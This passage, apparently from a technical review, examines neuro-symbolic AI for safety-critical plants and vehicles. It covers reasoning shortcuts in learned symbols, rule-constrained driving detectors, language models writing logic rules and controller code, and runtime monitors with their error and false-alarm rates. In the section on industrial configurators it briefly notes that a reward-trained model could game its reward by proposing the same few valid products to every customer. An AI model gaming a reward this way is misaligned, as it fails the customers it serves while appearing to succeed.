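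Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested three ways of using the rule of addition. DeepProbLog infers the sum from the symbols with probabilistic logic, Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, and the semantic loss adds a penalty during training. The training data included every possible pair of digits. Among 30 runs of each method that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the semantic-loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. For example, a network that reads both images at once can swap the two digits without changing the sum. When the researchers made the network process each image separately, none of the runs had a shortcut.

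Separate processing was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In MNIST-EvenOdd, training uses only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. A sum such as 12 can come from either kind of pair, so a model can swap even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100%.

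| Task | Method | F1 on labels | F1 on symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| BDD-OIA, trained with symbol labels | DeepProbLog | 68.2% | 60.5% |

A score near zero is far worse than guessing among ten digits. These models had learned a consistent but wrong code for the digits.

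BDD-OIA, the most realistic of these tests, uses frames from real driving. The model has to decide which of four actions, such as stopping or turning left, is appropriate. The symbols are 21 yes-or-no facts about the scene, such as whether the road is clear. The researchers used DeepProbLog here because it guarantees that the chosen actions comply with the rules, but its symbols were still poor. For some actions, the model reported the same combination of facts for scenes in which the true facts differed.

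*rsbench* (Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark suite that collects such tasks and includes a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. It also measures "concept collapse", the share of possible symbol combinations that a model never reports. In the valve example, a model that reports every no-flow state as "valve closed, pump running" uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The model that swaps the symbols uses all four, so its collapse is zero and the measure does not detect the error that endangered the technicians.

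Engineers can repair a model that has only swapped two symbols by exchanging the names, but renaming cannot recover the lost distinction if the model has merged several states into one. They need some examples with known symbols to find out which has happened.

Takemura and colleagues searched eight rsbench tasks for alternative meanings, stopping at 10,000. Each search took about half a second or less. They then tried to remove the shortcuts by adding constraints one at a time, each fixing the meaning of one symbol.

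| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if every meaning is used exactly once | Constraints added to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colours) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of random attempts |
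| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Not achieved |

For BDD-OIA, the procedure had to add as many constraints as there are symbols, so the original rules did very little to determine what the symbols mean. The counts for the last four tasks come from a simplified version with only a few synthetic examples, and the full training data might rule out some of these shortcuts.

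### What the remedies cost and recover

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. On BDD-OIA, this raised the F1 score on the symbols from 39% to 61%, but it required 21 labels per image and slightly lowered the score on the actions. The labels were also imperfect. In many scenes where a left turn was appropriate, the annotators had marked as absent the facts that would justify it, and the model learned to do the same.

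According to the survey, ruling out every shortcut requires, in the worst case, labels for every combination of symbols, and 21 yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations. Labelling only some of the symbols may achieve little. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled all the 4s and 9s in MNIST-EvenOdd, but the F1 score on the symbols was only 1% to 22%, depending on the method. When they added a penalty for using the symbols unequally, the score rose to 96% for DeepProbLog and 98% for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 31% for the semantic loss.

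In the valve example, a switch that detects the valve's position could supply the labels. But a firm that installs one should probably connect it directly to the maintenance rule, which would then not need the learned symbol.

#### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs far fewer labels. The network maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and a symbol's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that symbol becomes. With one labelled image per digit, concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 3–13% to 95–98%. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies gave only 33–64%.

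The results on real driving scenes were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, the F1 score on the BDD-OIA symbols rose from 8% to 16%. Both figures varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The 8% baseline is far below the 39% in the 2023 experiments, so the scores from the two studies are not comparable.

Prototypes work if examples of the same symbol lie close together and apart from those of other symbols. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, under this assumption, one labelled example per symbol rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every example would. Handwritten digits fit the assumption well, but a closed valve and a stopped pump may not, because both stop the flow and could produce very similar pressure signals.

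Performance can also fall when some symbols have no labelled examples. On a task with shapes and colours, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 94% to 65% when one symbol was unlabelled, and to 42% when two were. In a plant, the symbols without examples are likely to be the rare faults, which often matter most for safety.

#### Several tasks at once

A second task that uses the same symbols can rule out meanings that fit only the first task. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, models trained on the sums of a few digit pairs had an F1 score of about zero on the digits. Models trained on the products scored between 38% and 78%, and models trained on both scored at least 98%. This approach requires a second set of labels, and someone has to find a task that distinguishes the right symbols.

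The valve example shows why the choice of task matters. Suppose the firm also records whether the pump's motor draws current, which shows whether the pump is off. The number of shortcuts then falls from 26 to 3. But all three involve the valve's position while the pump is off, which is when maintenance is most likely, and in two of them the model classifies an open valve as closed. Having few shortcuts therefore doesn't guarantee that the risk is small. A label that depends on the valve even when the pump is off, such as whether pressure from the tank reaches the far side of the valve, would remove all three.

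#### Uncertainty over symbols

Some methods leave the shortcuts in place and are meant to make the model uncertain about the affected symbols. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes BEARS, a 2024 method that trains a group of networks, usually five to ten. All must fit the labels, but a penalty encourages them to use different symbols. When the valve is open and the pump is off, some networks would report a closed valve and others a stopped pump. Averaging their outputs gives each symbol a probability near 0.5, so the system can treat the valve's position as unknown and keep the line shut.

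Many existing models cannot express this kind of doubt because they treat the symbols as independent. If such a model gives "valve closed" and "pump off" a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives a 0.25 probability to an open valve with a running pump, which would produce flow and contradict the label. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about one of the symbols, even if it is the wrong one. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids the independence assumption with a single model that fills in the symbols step by step. In experiments, its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of BEARS.

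Engineers can then concentrate their labelling on the uncertain symbols, which takes fewer labels than choosing examples in the usual ways. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

#### Constraint analysis and logic programming

Constraint analysis can also reduce the number of labels needed. If engineers have a complete list of the meanings that fit the rules, they can request only the labels that distinguish between them. In Takemura and colleagues' example with four digits and eight possible assignments, knowing the true meanings of two outputs is enough to identify the right assignment. This method requires a complete list, which the search did not produce for either driving task.

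Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the rules guide training by writing them as a matrix. Each row is a rule and each column is a symbol or its negation, so a violation produces a correction for the particular symbols involved. They tested the method on MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4, starting with four rules (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6) and then adding more sums. The table compares the method's accuracy on the digits with that of DeepProbLog and NeurASP, an older system that uses a logic solver in training.

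| Number of rules | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

The original four rules determine the meanings of 0 and 1, which make up about 41% of the test images. This suggests that the two better methods learned those digits and confused the rest. The fifth rule, 0 + 2 = 2, determines the meaning of 2, and the sums 5 and 6 then determine 3 and 4, so the five rules leave no shortcut. The matrix method still got almost a third of the digits wrong. DeepProbLog got nearly everything wrong, including the 0s and 1s, so its training probably had not produced a mapping that fits the rules. A shortcut count of zero guarantees the right meanings only for models that fit the labels perfectly, and training may not produce such a model.

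Takemura and Inoue also tested another fault, in which a model satisfies a rule by never meeting its condition. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and added the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The model trained with semantic loss never classified a rotated 6 as a 9, so it satisfied the rule every time without recognising a single 6. The reactor's temperature estimator could likewise satisfy its rule by never reporting a hot mixture.

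The matrix method recognised 92% of the 6s in MNIST but only 42% in USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Takemura and Inoue tested it only on digits and leave open whether it works on more complex tasks.

### From a benchmark to a plant

None of these benchmarks uses data from a process plant. A digit is normally visible in its image, so a perfect network could read it, but a plant's signals may not be enough to determine what state the plant is in. If a closed valve and a stopped pump produce identical readings, no network can tell them apart, however it is trained, and the plant needs another sensor.

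The benchmark scores are also averages over test images similar to the training images. A concept accuracy of 98% means one symbol in 50 is wrong, which is far too high an error rate when the symbol determines whether technicians may open a line. A model that reads the valve correctly at normal pressure but wrongly during a shutdown could still score well if the test data contain few shutdowns.

A model that has worked for years may also become unsafe when the plant's rules change. In the valve example, the swapped symbols were harmless until the firm added the maintenance rule.

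For a system as small as the valve and pump, engineers can check the symbols directly by putting the line into each of its four states, confirming the state with a position switch and a motor contact, and comparing it with the model's output. This would expose any of the 26 shortcuts under the test conditions. Engineers would have to repeat the test after each retraining, sensor replacement or change of operating range. With 21 symbols, they could test only a small fraction of the combinations and would have to start with those in which a wrong symbol could hurt someone.

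## Experiments on adding rules and on writing them

A system whose symbols are all correct can still be unsafe because its model breaks the rules or because the rules are wrong. Researchers have measured how often models break rules, mainly on driving scenes. They have also tested how well people and language models write rules, and which mistakes software tools can catch.

### Driving scenes with 243 rules

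*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 rules to an existing collection of 22 driving videos. A detector draws a box around each road user or traffic light and gives it some of 41 labels, which describe what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Of the rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. Most of the others limit an action to certain agents. For example, only pedestrians and cyclists can be crossing the road. One rule requires every box to have an agent label, and another requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. The rules permit about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

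Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors without the rules. More than 90% of each detector's predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence the researchers required before assigning a label. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green. However, a typical prediction broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, those requiring an agent and a location. Many of the violations were therefore probably missing labels, which are less alarming than contradictions.

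They then added the rules to the training loss, to the output or to both. The table shows the results for the detector that scored best without rules. Mean average precision combines how many of the true labels a detector finds with how many of its labels are right, with a maximum score of 100.

| Use of the rules | Predictions that break a rule | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 92% | 30.78 |
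| Penalty in the training loss | No significant reduction | 31.78 |
| Output corrected with the fewest label changes | 0% | 30.56 |
| Output corrected, with reliable labels harder to change | 0% | 30.78 |
| Penalty and reliability-weighted correction | 0% | 31.81 |

The penalty improved accuracy slightly but did not remove the violations. The correction removed them and barely affected accuracy. Changing as few labels as possible lowered accuracy for all six detectors, but weighting each label by the detector's past accuracy on it avoided this drop. Finding the best correction is NP-complete, but with 41 labels a solver needed only about a millisecond.

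Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each method, so a gain of one point may be partly luck. The best version obeyed all 243 rules but scored only 32 out of 100.

Later experiments suggest that the penalty helps most when labelled data are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a detector on different shares of the same data. One version of the penalty raised the score from 26.8 to 30.8 with 20% of the labels, but lowered it from 33.4 to 32.2 with all of them. Another version raised the score with all the labels from 33.4 to 34.4. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) describes a larger American dataset with 251 rules. On that dataset, a penalty raised the score for locations from 15.7 to 16.9 but lowered the score for actions from 16.0 to 15.7, and training took 2.75 times as long.

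### When the rules and the data disagree

The rules in ROAD-Waymo were more useful for finding mistakes in the human labels. Software reported every label that broke a rule, and annotators checked the reports and corrected the labels. After four rounds, they had corrected 6,276 tracks of individual road users and lights, and no violations remained.

Giunchiglia and colleagues had resolved such conflicts the other way, keeping a rule only if every human label in the dataset was consistent with it. This filter removed the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some labels were wrong. When a rule and the data conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

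They also left out the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, since pedestrians often do not. This rule describes how people ought to behave, so it does not belong in a perception system. A detector that enforced it on every output would have to relabel anyone who stepped into the road elsewhere. It could remove the pedestrian's "crossing" label, and the car might then not brake.

### Language models that write rules

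Giunchiglia and colleagues considered writing 243 rules negligible work compared with labelling the videos, but it still requires someone who can write formal logic. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models can write the rules instead. They gave each model a plain-language description and a list of the symbols with their meanings, and asked it to write a formula.

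They compared each formula with a reference by counting the combinations of symbols that both permit. Precision is the share of combinations the model's formula permits that the reference also permits. Recall is the share of the reference's combinations that the model's formula permits, and F1 combines the two. The table shows results for the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, averaged over several prompts and output formats.

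| Benchmark | Content | F1 | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| satbench | 1,041 logic puzzles | 0.96 | 0.0% |
| auto-nesy-bench | 18 neuro-symbolic tasks, including ROAD-R | 0.79 | 7.8% |
| dcpbench | 85 combinatorial problems | 0.32 | 18.0% |

The weakest model scored 0.04 on the neuro-symbolic tasks, and more than half of its formulas had syntax errors. Across all models, more detailed descriptions raised the average F1 on these tasks from 0.33 to 0.46, so results depend partly on how well the user can already state the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and the strongest current models may do better.

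Recall was generally higher than precision, which means that the formulas tended to permit too much. For a safety rule, this is the more dangerous kind of error, because an overly permissive rule may have no visible effect until an accident, whereas people notice when an overly strict one stops the plant unnecessarily.

Bortolotti and colleagues then used the formulas in constraint layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability. With the best prompt and format, gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly equivalent to the reference. One smaller model failed to write a usable formula for six of the tasks, and another failed for seven.

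Predictions usually changed little, even when the formula was wrong. On a route-finding task, gpt-oss-120b's formula permitted 1.75 times as many outputs as the reference, but the predictor's F1 fell by only 0.03. The researchers suggest that the network had learned from the training data to avoid the extra outputs. If so, nothing enforces the missing part of the rule, and the network may break it on unfamiliar inputs.

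Prediction scores are a poor test of whether the rules are correct. On ROAD-R, the generated formula permitted 3% more combinations than the reference, and the predictor's F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.22. But on a task with shapes and colours, F1 fell by the same amount even though the generated formula was equivalent to the reference.

The study covers only propositional logic, which has no notion of time. Many safety requirements need temporal logic, where small words can change the meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives an example from aircraft navigation in which GPT-4o treated "unless" as "if not", when the requirement meant "until". Suppose the reactor's feed must stay shut unless an operator presses a button to confirm that the cooling works. With "if not", the feed may flow only while the operator is holding the button down. With "until", it may flow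 any time after the first press, even if the cooling fails an hour later. The sentence alone does not determine which meaning the plant needs.

### Product configurators

An industrial configurator turns a customer's requirements into a product that the factory can build. Traditional configurators use a solver to check each choice an engineer enters. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Industrial Configuration* (Valerio, Kogler and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Siemens on configurators that accept requests in plain language. In the company's internal evaluations, language models without a solver invented features, gave real features impossible values, combined features that the factory could not build together, and proposed valid products that did not meet the customer's needs.

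In their most mature design, a solver restricts the language model while it writes. At every step, software removes any word fragment that would break the required format or name an unknown feature. Whenever the model completes an element of the product, the solver works out which choices remain possible. For example, if the model selects an electric motor, it may have to specify the input voltage and torque before it can continue.

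This design prevents invented features, impossible values and products that break the factory's rules, provided the rules are correct. It cannot ensure that the product suits the customer, because the solver has no formal statement of what the customer wants. If a customer needs a motor for an explosive atmosphere and the model misses this requirement, the solver will accept an ordinary motor that the factory can build.

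Siemens also describes training the model with the solver's verdict as a reward. The trained model runs faster because it no longer needs the solver for each answer, but it may still break a rule. It could also earn high rewards by proposing the same few valid products to every customer. To prevent this, the reward includes another language model's score for how well the product meets the request, so checking the customer's needs also relies on a learned model. Valerio and colleagues give no success rates. They call their experiments on industrial products preliminary and note that real configurators can involve millions of variables and constraints.

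### Controller code

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that controls machines. It repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads sensors, runs its program and sets outputs such as motors and valves. Language models can write these programs, and a compiler can check that a program is valid code.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested eight language models on 301 programming tasks. They used each model directly and in three workflows that add steps such as planning and repair. Of 9,632 attempts, 84% compiled, but only 72% produced the same outputs as a reference program after every scan. A new method generates five candidate programs, repairs them using compiler messages and selects one using tests. With this method, 83% of attempts matched the reference outputs, compared with 75% for the models used directly.

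In programs that compiled but behaved wrongly, the most common faults were incorrect updates of outputs (27%), arithmetic or boundary mistakes (22%), and errors in timing or the order of calls (16%). In one task, the program had to shift four stored bits by one place. The generated code overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four places. The outputs were wrong for two scans before a reset hid the mistake. Infrequent checks can miss such brief errors. Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

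Matching a reference program does not show that a machine will work, because the machine's response affects what the program should do next. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects generated programs to simulated machines. It includes 100 tasks, such as positioning equipment and handing over workpieces, and tests each program under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of cases on easy and medium tasks but only 25% on hard ones, where separate jobs share equipment.

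They also adapted four published workflows that check the model's code, all using GPT-5.5. Some include a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. The table's last column shows the share of executed cases in which the machine broke a safety constraint, such as a ban on conflicting commands.

| Method | Main checks on the model's work | Task success | Safety violations |
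|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | None | 61.1% | 19.2% |
| LLM4PLC | Compiler, and a model checker applied to a plan of the program | 57.9% | 19.4% |
| Agents4PLC | Compiler, and a model checker applied to the code | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| SemaPLC | Compiler and test runs | 55.4% | 19.1% |

None of the workflows gave a consistent improvement, partly because the model checkers often did not finish. In Agents4PLC, the checker ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. On the 11 tasks for which it verified every property, the programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety constraint. On the tasks where it ran out of time, they succeeded in 42% of cases and broke a safety constraint in 24%. Verification may not have caused this difference, because the tasks the checker could finish were probably easier. LLM4PLC's model checker accepted only one plan,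 and that result applied to GPT-5.5's model of the plan, not to the final code.

The most common failure was a program not completing its task by the deadline, which happened in 73% of the failed or unsafe cases across all the language models and workflows. Doubling the final deadline rescued fewer than 2% of these programs, so most were not simply slow. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated machines with real ones, so success rates in a factory could differ.

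### Three faults in a set of rules

Rules can contradict one another, leave out a hazard, or state the wrong requirement. For example, the reactor's engineers might add a rule that the feed valve must be open whenever the feed pump is running, to keep pressure from building up in the pipe. The existing rule shuts the valve when the mixture is hot. If the mixture is hot and the pump is running, no valve position satisfies both rules.

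A solver can find this contradiction, but only if engineers ask whether every possible combination of inputs leaves at least one permitted output. If they ask only whether all the rules can be true at once, the answer is yes, for example when the mixture is cool. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes work that automates such checks, including a method in which a language model writes code that calls a solver to look for contradictions between written requirements.

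No solver can find a missing rule from the rules alone, because an incomplete set of rules, even an empty one, can be consistent. The reactor's rule about hot mixtures contradicts nothing, but it does not stop unreacted feed from building up while the stirrer is off. Giunchiglia and colleagues do not claim that their 243 driving rules are complete.

A rule that states the wrong requirement can pass every formal check. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a signal called X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. The language model treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready. It wrote code that waited for X22 before opening the gripper, and properties that required this wait. The model checker confirmed that the code had these properties. In the simulation, the gripper never opened, because X22 could turn on only after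 the release.

The model checker missed this because it had no model of the machine and let X22 take any value at any time, so it included runs in which the signal came on before the release, which cannot happen on the machine. The code and its check also came from the same misunderstanding. Here the mistake only stopped the work, but a misread signal could make a machine move too early.

### Expert review

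An expert who knows the plant can notice any of the three faults, including a missing rule, but formal rules are difficult to read. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge sets of rules for a team of robots in a simple game of capture the flag. For each set, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

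Participants tended to approve the rules, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. People familiar with formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Only 13 of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods, and none was judging a system they had worked on, so plant engineers might do better on their own rules. Still, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that a rule is correct if reviewers tend to approve faulty rules.

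### Counterexamples

A counterexample gives engineers a particular situation to examine instead of a formula. A model checker produces one when code breaks a property, which exposes mistakes in the code but not in the property. Engineers can also have a solver list states that the rules permit, then look for dangerous ones. For the reactor, one such state is "mixture cool, stirrer stopped, feed valve open". A process engineer could recognise the danger without reading any logic, and so discover that a rule is missing.

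This works only if somebody looks at the right state. The ROAD-R rules permit about 5 million combinations, so reviewers of a set that size would have to choose a small sample, perhaps of states close to known hazards. A plant simulation can find dangerous or blocked states without a reviewer, as it did with X22, but only those that arise from behaviour its designers included.

### Back-translation

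Back-translation turns a formula into plain language again, so someone can compare it with the original requirement. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the comparison. Software translates the requirement into a formula, the formula back into words, and those words into a second formula, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, at least one step has changed the meaning, and a language model examines all the versions to find which step was responsible. The method needs no reference formula, so it is practical for new requirements.

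A round-trip check can reveal a lost condition or an ambiguous word such as "unless". But two equivalent formulas may both be wrong, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation. For example, the rule "open the gripper only if X22 is on" would probably survive the round trip unchanged, because the mistake concerns the meaning of X22.

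An explanation of the model's assumptions would be more useful in that case. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which tested six language models on 15 requirements, recommends that developers use the models' explanations to check how the models interpreted each requirement. In the gripper task, the explanations attached to the generated properties described X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready. Anyone who compared these explanations with the task's list of signals could have found the mistake before running the program.

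## Measurements of runtime monitors

A system can pass every check before installation and still break its rules in operation, for example because a sensor drifts or the plant starts making a new product. A runtime monitor checks the system while it runs and reports violations. It can alert an operator or trigger a safe action, such as handing control to the verified controller in a Simplex design. The protection it gives depends on how many dangerous errors it catches and how quickly, but too many false alarms can make it impractical to use.

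### What a monitor can watch

Monitors differ mainly in the signals they use. For the reactor's learned temperature estimator, an input monitor could check that the pressures and flows resemble those in the training data. A monitor of internal signals could compare the network's activations with those it usually produces when its estimate is right. An output monitor could reject an estimate that jumps by 20 °C in a second, since a large vessel cannot heat up that fast. A state monitor could check the plant directly with a separate temperature probe.

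*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) classifies monitors by the threat they address. Operating-domain monitors check that the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. Most are simple rules, which engineers can verify. Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data and usually have to learn from examples what is normal. A third group checks the model's internal signals or outputs for signs of error. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

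Internal signals can help predict failures, but *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that ordinary states and outputs can too. Engineers should therefore check that a monitor of internal signals catches errors that a simpler monitor would miss.

### A rule with a deadline

Some rules concern the order and timing of events, such as "if the pressure exceeds the limit, the valve opens within two seconds". In temporal logic, this is

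G(high → F≤2 open)

where G means "at every moment" and F≤2 means "at some moment in the next two seconds". Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, define three verdicts for such a rule. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the events so far would satisfy the rule, "false" if every continuation would break it, and "not yet known" otherwise. The table follows the valve rule through one sequence of events.

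| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Pressure normal, valve closed | Not yet known |
| 3.0 s | Pressure exceeds the limit | Not yet known (deadline 5.0 s) |
| 4.5 s | Valve opens | Not yet known |
| 6.0 s | Pressure normal again, valve closes | Not yet known |
| 10.0 s | Pressure exceeds the limit | Not yet known (deadline 12.0 s) |
| Just after 12.0 s | None | False |
| 13.0 s | Valve opens | False |

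The valve meets its deadline the first time, but the monitor can never return "true" for this rule while the plant is running, because the pressure could rise again. Just after 12.0 seconds, the verdict becomes "false" because the deadline has passed, even though no new event has arrived. The monitor therefore needs a clock. If it ran only when an event arrived, it would not report the fault until the valve opened at 13.0 seconds. The late opening does not change the verdict, since, as *Runtime Verification* (2026) proves, a "true" or "false" verdict is permanent.

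Runtime monitors often compute verdicts by formula progression. After each observation, the software replaces the rule with whatever remains to be satisfied. At 10.0 seconds, the remaining rule is "the valve opens by 12.0 seconds, and the original rule holds from now on". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that this method is correct for rules without clock times.

The monitor returns "false" only after the valve has missed its two-second deadline. If a backup valve has to act before then, engineers need a second monitor with a shorter deadline, such as one second, to trigger it.

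A runtime monitor may be useless for a rule that sets no deadline. Any finite record of events can continue in ways that satisfy or violate the rule "the valve eventually opens after every pressure rise", so the verdict always stays "not yet known". A variant described in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) divides this verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". It returns "presumably true" for a safety rule that has not been violated so far, which is more informative for an operator but does not guarantee that the rule will continue to hold.

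A runtime monitor's verdicts are only as reliable as the symbols it evaluates. If "open" comes from the command sent to the valve instead of a position switch, the monitor will not detect a stuck valve. Zheng and colleagues add that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly, because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate.

### Temporal rules with learned symbols

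*Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, 2025) tested temporal rules on symbols supplied by a neural network. Each sequence had 10 to 25 steps, with three images of sound recordings at each step. The network identified the images, a logic program worked out which events had occurred, and an automaton tracked whether the sequence obeyed the rule. A purely neural version replaced the logic program and the automaton with further networks. The table shows how often each version classified a whole sequence correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

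| Rule | Neuro-symbolic | Neural only |
|---|---|---|
| After event r, event p never happens | 63% | 50% |
| Event s follows every event p | 71% | 59% |
| Between events q and r, event s answers every event p | 52% | 50% |

The neuro-symbolic version did better on the first two rules, but no result was close to what a safety monitor needs. The two-point difference on the last rule could easily be due to chance, since the test set had only 100 sequences.

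Lorello and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the automaton stage, which overfitted the training sequences and did badly on new ones. They had supplied the correct rules and labels for every stage, which a real plant would seldom have. The logic program also made errors, and was right about 83% to 87% of the time. If its errors were independent, even 87% accuracy at each step would give a fully correct ten-step sequence only about 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰).

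### Misses, false alarms and delay

If the temperature estimator makes a dangerous error once per 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 5% of these errors, undetected errors occur 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once every 2.3 years. For a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the least strict end of SIL 2, this rate is 50 times too high. To meet the target, the monitor could miss at most 0.1% of the errors.

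To show with 95% confidence that a runtime monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of dangerous errors, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 such errors, and it would have to catch them all. If one error occurs every 1,000 hours, collecting that many would take about three million hours of operation. Engineers therefore have to create errors artificially, and the result applies to the plant only if those errors resemble the real ones.

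False alarms add up quickly because the monitor runs so often. A monitor that checks once a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. Over 1,000 hours, it would raise about 3,600 false alarms and catch at most one dangerous error. Operators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and if each alarm shut the plant down, the plant would rarely run for more than an hour. Limiting false alarms to one a month would require a rate of about 1 in 2.6 million checks.

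Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall to 0.001³, or about one in 32 years. But a dirty sensor can cause a long run of false alarms, so the improvement may be much smaller. The rule also delays every real alarm by two seconds.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more errors. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warned about every input would make the network safe but useless. A detection rate is therefore informative only together with the false-alarm rate.

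A delay in the monitor's warning reduces the safety margin, just as the closing time of the reactor's valve does. A monitor may give failed runs higher scores than successful ones and still warn too late for anyone to act. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of robot control, recommends setting the alarm threshold on separate data and then measuring misses, false alarms and usable lead time.

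### Experiments with unfamiliar inputs

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked that the aircraft's position and angles were within the intended approach path. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared the values in the layer just before the network's output with the values that layer produced for correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

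| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The monitors of operating conditions and image appearance rejected almost the same share of correct results as of errors, so they did little better than rejecting images at random. The monitor of internal signals was more selective. Together, the three caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected so many correct results that the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Some of these rejections were intended, since the operating-conditions monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approach path even when the network handles them well. Still, Dario and colleagues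 consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

In a further test on artificially degraded images, the appearance monitor caught 96% of the errors in the heaviest fog but also rejected 94% of the correct results. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, it caught only 16% of the errors.
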